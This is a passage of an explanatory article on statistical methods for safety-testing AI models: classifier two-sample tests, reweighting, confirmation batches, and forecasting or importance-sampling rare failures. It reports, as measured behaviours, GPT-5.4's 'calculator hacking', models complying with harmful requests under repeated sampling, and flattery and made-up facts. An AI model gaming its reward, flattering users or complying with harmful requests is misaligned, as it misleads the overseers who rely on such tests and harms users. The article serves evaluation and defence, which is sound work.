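If the sets come from the same distribution, each of the classifier's answers has a 50% chance of being right. With 30 conversations from each set and half of the 60 kept for testing, the classifier needs at least 20 correct answers out of 30 for a p-value below 0.05.

The equal numbers matter because, if the tester used all 430 conversations, a classifier that always answered "fixed set" would be right 93% of the time.

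Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the approximate chance of detecting a real difference,

Φ[(ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/2) / √(¼ − ε²)],

where n is the number of test examples, ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds one half, α is the significance level and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 30 test examples, a classifier with a true accuracy of 70% would reveal the difference about 72% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy only 29% of the time.

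*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes these tests as unsuitable for small data sets because they can't use the whole sample for the final comparison. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tried a classifier method on a range of artificial changes to images. It detected 21% of the changes with 100 new images and 67% with 10,000. So if a test fails to separate two small sets, that is weak evidence that they are alike.

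In the invented case, sample size hardly matters because length alone shows which set nearly every conversation came from. Where the difference is less obvious, the tester can read the conversations that the classifier assigned most confidently, or check which features it used. The result also depends on the classifier's input. In Mehri and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated users, the gap was much larger when they compared descriptions of behaviour instead of raw text.

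### Different inputs can have the same failure rate

A classifier may separate two sets of inputs by a feature that has no effect on failures. If one generator ends every message with "thanks" and another never does, a classifier can tell their messages apart perfectly, but the assistant may fail equally often with both.

Rabanser and colleagues found harmless differences of this kind in two image collections. One contained photographs of objects from all sides, which they split so that a model was trained on views from one side and tested on views from the other. Their method detected the change, but the model's accuracy didn't suffer. The other collection was MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, whose standard training and test sets also differed. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right (p = 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰), and again this did no apparent harm.

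They suggest checking whether a difference matters by measuring the model's accuracy on the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new set. For an assistant, this means checking whether failures are concentrated in the conversations that look least like the fixed set. In the invented case, all 30 conversations look unlike the fixed set, so the check can't be used to explain why 3 failed and 27 didn't.

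*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) calls a change harmful only if accuracy falls by more than sampling noise could explain. That threshold is about 4.8 percentage points with 1,280 samples but would be about 32 points with 30, so a test that small would miss most changes a safety tester cares about. The threshold is deliberately cautious because it is set without assuming a failure rate, whereas exact tests account for how rare failures are.

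One can also wrongly rule out the inputs, because two sets may look alike overall but differ in a few conversations that cause most of the failures. When Rabanser and colleagues altered only a tenth of the new images, their best method, given 100 images, detected the change in about a quarter of cases.

### Comparing similar conversations

A more direct test is to compare failure rates within the same kind of situation. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a method for this. In one example, a model trained in West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people the model already predicted poorly, or kinds of people who were rare in West Virginia. Or similar people may be more likely to have a job in one state than in the other.

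To distinguish these explanations, Cai and colleagues reweight both data sets to a shared mix that contains only situations found in both. If a situation makes up a share p of the old set and q of the new one, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to

pq / (p + q).

Let r₁ and r₂ be the failure rates in the old and new sets, and s₁ and s₂ the rates after reweighting each set to the shared mix. The gap then splits into three parts:

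r₂ − r₁ = (s₁ − r₁) + (s₂ − s₁) + (r₂ − s₂).

The outer parts come from differences in the mix of inputs. The middle part, s₂ − s₁, is the difference in failure rates on similar inputs, so it includes any effect of a changed model, setting or grader.

In the invented case, only long conversations appear in both sets, so they make up the whole shared mix. The table compares the correct split with the one the tester would calculate from the observed failures.

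| Part of the gap | From the true rates | From the observed failures |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ − r₁, mix | 9.8 points | 0 |
| s₂ − s₁, similar conversations | 0 | 10 points |
| r₂ − s₂, mix | 0 | 0 |

The inputs explain the entire gap, but in the observed data it appears to come entirely from similar conversations failing at different rates. This is because the reweighted failure rate for the fixed set depends on only four long conversations, all of which passed. If long conversations were equally likely to fail in both sets, all 3 failures would still fall among the 30 fresh ones 68% of the time. The apparent 10-point difference is therefore no evidence of a change in the model or grader.

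If the fixed set had no long conversations, pq would be zero for every situation and there would be no shared mix. No statistical adjustment could then distinguish between the inputs and the other causes. The tester would need new data, such as about 100 long conversations written by the people who wrote the fixed set. If the assistant fails around 10 of them, it has trouble with long conversations whoever writes them. If it fails almost none, the generator's conversations must be harder in some other way. The generator could also write short exchanges, to check whether the assistant handles them as well as the short ones in the fixed set.

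Matching conversations by length may not be enough. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024), which studies how estimated effects carry over to new populations, finds that differences in recorded characteristics can't fully explain the total shift. For example, two long conversations about leaving a job can still differ in how often the user pushes back, which the tester may not have recorded.

### Confirming the gap with new samples

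The 3 failures led the tester to suspect long requests for advice, so they can't be an independent test of that suspicion. The tester needs a new batch, and should write down the hypothesis, the number of conversations and the criterion for success before generating the batch.

For example, the tester could predict that the assistant fails in more than 1% of these conversations, just above the upper limit for the fixed set. The tester might plan to generate 100 conversations and treat five or more failures as confirmation. If the true failure rate were 10%, the test would confirm the prediction 98% of the time. It would do so 56% of the time if the rate were 5%, and 0.3% of the time if the rate were 1%. Because a first batch that attracts attention often overstates the failure rate, the tester may want to generate more than 100 conversations.

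The second batch should come from the same generator, with the same settings, to test whether the result repeats. A third should use the same scenarios but a different generator, preferably one known to simulate users differently, since Mehri and colleagues found that all but a few simulators behave similarly. If the assistant and grader stay the same, any difference between these batches comes from the generator.

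Where possible, the tester should also examine live traffic. A random sample of 100 live conversations would contain only about 20 long ones and 2 failures. Sampling 100 long conversations instead would give about 10 failures and a much better comparison with the generated batches. Multiplying the failure rate of long conversations by their 20% share of traffic gives their contribution to the overall live failure rate.

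| Second batch, same generator | Third batch, different generator | Long live conversations | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few failures | Not yet needed | Not yet needed | The first batch was unusual, or something changed between the batches |
| Many | Few | Few | Something specific to the first generator causes the failures |
| Many | Few | Many | The first generator reproduces a real difficulty that the other misses |
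| Many | Many | Many | The assistant has trouble with this kind of conversation |
| Many | Many | Few | The generators share an unrealistic feature, or the test environment differs from the live service |

For the last row, the tester can use OpenAI's method, which is to take the long live conversations and regenerate their final replies in the test environment. If many of the new replies fail, the environment is probably the cause. If few do, the generated conversations are more likely the cause. A tester without access to live traffic can't tell the last two rows apart, even if every generated batch shows the same failures.

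## Can a small sample forecast failures too rare to appear in it?

The invented assistant fails in a tenth of long conversations, so a batch of 100 is enough to confirm the problem. Many of the faults that worry developers are far rarer. GPT-5.4's calculator hacking occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a tester who checks one reply in each of 50 representative conversations has a 1.7% chance of seeing it.

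| Failure rate | Conversations for a 95% chance of one sighting | Chance of a sighting in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 39% |
| 35.2 in 100,000 | about 8,500 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 200,000 | about 600,000 | 0.025% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 0.0005% |

Even the failure rate in the table's last row matters to a large developer. ChatGPT reportedly receives over 2.5 billion messages a day (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*). At that volume, a failure in one of every 10 million replies would happen about 250 times a day. OpenAI says that replaying a million conversations is unlikely to reveal a failure this rare, and the chance of seeing one is about 10%.

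Measuring a failure rate takes more data than seeing one failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues estimate that measuring a probability of 1 in 100,000 may require about a million samples. Those samples would contain about ten failures, and the 95% interval would still run from roughly half the observed rate to nearly twice it.

### What OpenAI's audit could detect

Williams and colleagues used similar arithmetic when they predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a certain rate. They defined this detectable rate as the smallest θ for which

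P(fewer than m cases in N replies) ≤ α / M.

They counted on the audit to notice a behaviour only if the sample contained at least m = 10 cases of it. They allowed for up to M = 10 new behaviours and a total chance of error of α = 5%, or 0.5% for each behaviour. With a sample size N of about 700,000, the threshold rate is 2.86 per 100,000. A behaviour at that rate would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only 0.5% of samples.

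The limit of ten new behaviours has little effect on the result, since allowing for 100 would raise the threshold only to about 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten or more cases matters more. If the audit overlooked one in five of these behaviours, regardless of how common they were, the chance of missing any given one would be at least 20%, however large the sample.

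With 50 conversations, a person could read everything, so one sighting might be enough. Keeping the other settings the same, the formula becomes

(1 − θ)⁵⁰ = 0.005,

which gives a threshold of about 10%. If the reader needed ten sightings to recognise a new fault, the threshold would be about 36%.

### Rare prompts and rare replies

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can arise in different ways. One prompt in 10,000 may trigger the failure every time, while the others never do. Or every prompt may trigger it in one reply out of 10,000, because the model's replies are partly random. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure in each case.

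| Test | A few prompts always trigger it | Every prompt rarely triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts, one reply each | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50 prompts, 600 replies each | 0.5% | 95% |
| 30,000 prompts, one reply each | 95% | 95% |

Sampling more replies to the same prompts therefore helps only if those prompts can trigger the failure.

Models give some harmful replies only rarely, even to risky prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request with normal randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

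With so many replies, even rare false alarms from the grader could add up. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce at least one flag on 63% of requests even if the model always refused. The Olmo result suggests a much lower rate, at most about 1 in 50,000 if false alarms were equally likely on every request. The grader would have to make many more mistakes on Llama's replies than on Olmo's to explain the 74%.

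The two kinds of rarity overlap in practice, because a prompt's wording affects how often it triggers a failure. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 requests. They estimated that Phi-4 would respond harmfully to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly once in a million replies. For one rewrite of that question, the estimate was 19%. They chose that rewrite because it had the highest estimate, so it isn't typical, but it shows that even many replies to one wording may reveal little about another.

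### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses repeated replies to forecast what will happen with a much larger set of prompts. Each prompt has an elicitation probability p, the chance that a reply to it shows the behaviour. The method converts p to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and looks at the share of prompts, S(ψ), that score above each value. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores roughly follow a straight line:

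log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The researchers fit this line to the ten highest-scoring prompts and extend it to a share of 1/n. The line's score at that point is their forecast of the riskiest prompt's score in a deployment of n prompts.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. This tenfold increase in prompts reduces the size of the exponent by a quarter, from 4 to 3. On the fitted line, it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase, to 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.69 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then trigger the behaviour in about 2% of replies (10⁻¹·⁶⁹), while the riskiest in a test set of 1,000 might trigger it in no more than 0.1%.

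The researchers tested the method on prompts written by a Claude model, 100,000 for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

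Most of these experiments measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without sampling replies. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and checked for a keyword associated with useful instructions. The forecasts of the highest elicitation probability in this test were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

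Thirty pass-or-fail results are not enough for this method. With one reply per prompt, every estimated elicitation probability is either 0 or 1, and if all 30 conversations pass, every estimate is 0 and there is no line to fit. A tester could sample thousands of replies to each prompt, but the ten riskiest prompts would still make up a third of the set, too large a share to count as an extreme tail.

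Extrapolation can also fail if a rare group of prompts triggers failures at a different rate from the rest. Suppose one live prompt in 10,000 belongs to a group that triggers a failure half the time. A random set of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none from that group, and the fitted line would then describe only the other prompts. The researchers acknowledge that their evaluation sets may be too small to capture the extreme tail.

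*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tries to make such forecasts more reliable by training the model so that its risk scores on a large set of tasks are easier to predict from its scores on a small set. It also warns that if safety training lowers every score by the same factor, the tail's shape doesn't change, so the forecast may still underestimate the worst case.

### Oversampling and correcting

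A tester who already suspects that a situation is risky can use importance sampling, which means testing it more often than it occurs in live traffic and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose that conversations about stopping a medication make up 0.1% of live traffic, and the assistant fails in 5% of them and almost never elsewhere. The live failure rate is then about 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 per 100,000 conversations.

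A random sample of 1,000 live conversations would contain about one on this subject and would have only a 5% chance of showing any failure. If the tester instead draws 500 medication conversations and 500 others, about 25 should fail. Medication conversations make up 50% of the sample and 0.1% of live traffic, so the tester has oversampled them by a factor of 500. Each failure therefore counts as 1/500 of a failure, and the estimate is

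(25 × 1/500) / 1,000 = 0.00005,

or 5 per 100,000, as it should be.

The general formula gives each sampled item x the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is its probability in live traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test sample. The average of these weights over the whole sample, with passes counted as zero, estimates the live failure rate. This estimate is unbiased if the weights are correct and the sample can include every situation in which a failure could occur.

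Oversampling reduces uncertainty only about the situations it covers. In the example, 500 conversations on other subjects without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 600 per 100,000 for those subjects. If one of those 500 had contained a failure, it would have counted as roughly two failures and added about 200 per 100,000 to the estimate, far more than all 25 medication failures combined. The estimate of 5 per 100,000 therefore looks precise but depends on the tester's belief that failures almost never happen elsewhere.

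A random sample alongside the targeted one gives some protection against this. *RealCompanion* (2026), which tests models on people's long-running conversations, uses this design to study messages that require the model to remember something said much earlier. One sample is drawn without regard to whether messages need memory, and the other includes extra messages that do. In the first sample, 3.4% of messages referred to something far back in the conversation, close to the 3.7% found in a check of 11,369 messages. The paper reports model comparisons separately for each sample, because the first estimates how often such messages occur and the second contains enough of them to analyse.

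### Searching for inputs that trigger a rare output

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) applied importance sampling to prompts. They estimated how often a particular token (a word or word fragment) would be a small language model's most probable next token. The same input always gave the same output, so an output was rare only because the inputs that produced it were rare.

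In one study, researchers chose tokens that the models output with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs, but they allowed each estimation method only 65,536 model calls. Counting how often a token appeared in that many calls would almost always have given zero.

Two of the researchers' methods search for inputs that make the target token more likely, then correct for the search with importance weights. Another uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before choosing a token. It splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. This method assumes the two parts are independent,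 but the researchers only made them uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

The search methods gave the best results overall, and the recombination method also beat simple counting. But a search can fail even when a good estimate is possible. If a model scrambled its input with a secure hash function, no one could practically find an input that led to a particular output, although the output's probability would be easy to calculate by treating the function as random.

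Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the search methods often find no input that triggers the rarest tokens, and so estimate their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, but a real tester wouldn't know those probabilities. The recombination method avoids zeros but tends to overestimate rare probabilities. Parulekar and Liu suggest that overestimates may be preferable for a tester looking for catastrophic risks, while their own method, which was less biased in their tests, may be preferable for one who has to limit false alarms.

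These experiments differ greatly from testing a chatbot. Wu and Hilton used models with one to four layers and drew each input's tokens independently, so most of the text was nonsense. They could calculate the probability of every input because they defined the distribution themselves.

### Making rare replies more common

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling on replies to a fixed prompt. They made a less safe version of each model by adjusting its activations in a direction associated with harmful replies. They sampled replies from this version and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the modified one.

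Suppose the unsafe version gives 200 harmful replies out of 1,000, and each of those 200 is 2,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original model. The original's estimated rate of harmful replies is then (200/2,000)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, simple counting would require about 30,000 replies from the original for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply.

The method works poorly if the unsafe version's harmful replies are unlike those the original would give. To keep the two close, the researchers mixed the unsafe version's word probabilities with the original's, or let the original take over after the first few words. They report that the method matched estimates from simple counting while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for flattery and made-up facts on small sets of leading questions.

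The main comparison left out requests with no harmful reply among 10,000 ordinary ones, which was about 82% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B. The method's estimates for the rarest replies, some below 1 in a billion, therefore remain largely unchecked. The method also requires the model's weights, so an outside tester couldn't use it on a model such as GPT-5.4.

Liu, Didier and colleagues avoid the need for an unsafe version. Their method pauses the original model partway through writing many replies, groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to become harmful, and copies the likelier ones. If it copies a reply ten times, each copy carries a tenth of the original weight. Adding the weights of the replies that turn out harmful gives an unbiased estimate, though a less precise one if the grouping is poor. This method also uses the model's internal activations, and each estimate applies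 to only one prompt.

### Whose prompts does the forecast describe?

A tester can turn these estimates into a live failure rate only if the test prompts match live traffic or are weighted to correct the difference. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Its experiments drew both from the same generator, so they tested forecasts at a larger scale but not under a change in users. The paper suggests drawing prompts from past conversations or a small trial with users, but warns that people may use a new model differently and attackers may adapt to it.

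Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk on unseen prompts, but they split the rewrites of their 309 requests at random and used 30% to predict the other 70%. The two sets probably contained many versions of the same requests, and the second was only a little over twice as large as the first. The researchers propose a model of ordinary users' prompts as future work, and describe how to extend their method to longer conversations with a user simulator. Their weights would correct for using the unsafe version of the assistant, but not for differences between simulated and real users, so the method would estimate the failure rate in conversations with simulated users.

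The mismatch matters less when a generator is used only to find failures. *PosteriorBench* (2026) treats this search as a separate problem, where the goal is to find transcripts that show a given behaviour and that the model would be reasonably likely to produce. Without the second condition, an aggressive search may find failures too rare to occur in use.

Suppose an assistant fails in 10% of conversations about stopping a medication and nowhere else, and that these conversations make up 0.35% of live traffic. The live failure rate is then 35 per 100,000, so 30 random live conversations have a 1% chance of showing the failure. If a generator writes 30 conversations about this subject only, the chance is 96%. But the tester would expect the same results from the generated conversations if the subject made up 5% of live traffic, for a live failure rate of 500 per 100,000, or one conversation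 in a million, for a rate of 1 in 10 million.

Wu and Hilton note that any method of finding failures can also estimate their rate if testers can compute the importance weights. A tester may be able to calculate how likely the generator was to write a particular synthetic conversation. But nobody knows how likely real users are to produce exactly the same conversation, so testers cannot compute its weight.

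The developer can instead estimate the share of live traffic on each subject. A random sample of 10,000 live conversations would contain about 35 on stopping a medication, giving a share of roughly 0.24–0.49%. The developer would have to sort the sample by subject but wouldn't need to find any failures in it. If 3 of 30 generated conversations on the subject fail, the interval for the failure rate is 2.1–26.5%. Multiplying that by a share of 0.35% gives a live rate of about 7 to 93 failures per 100,000 conversations. That range is wide, and uncertainty about the share would widen it further, but 30 random live conversations without a failure would rule out only rates above about 9,500 per 100,000.

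A small synthetic sample can help forecast a failure too rare to appear in a small live one, but only if the assistant fails about as often in the generated conversations as in real ones on the same subject. The forecast covers only failures on that subject, so the total live rate may be higher. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for their replays of old conversations, choosing more that are likely to cause failures and then correcting for that selection. They warn that even this may miss rare failures caused by a model's new abilities, if the old conversations give it too few chances to use them.
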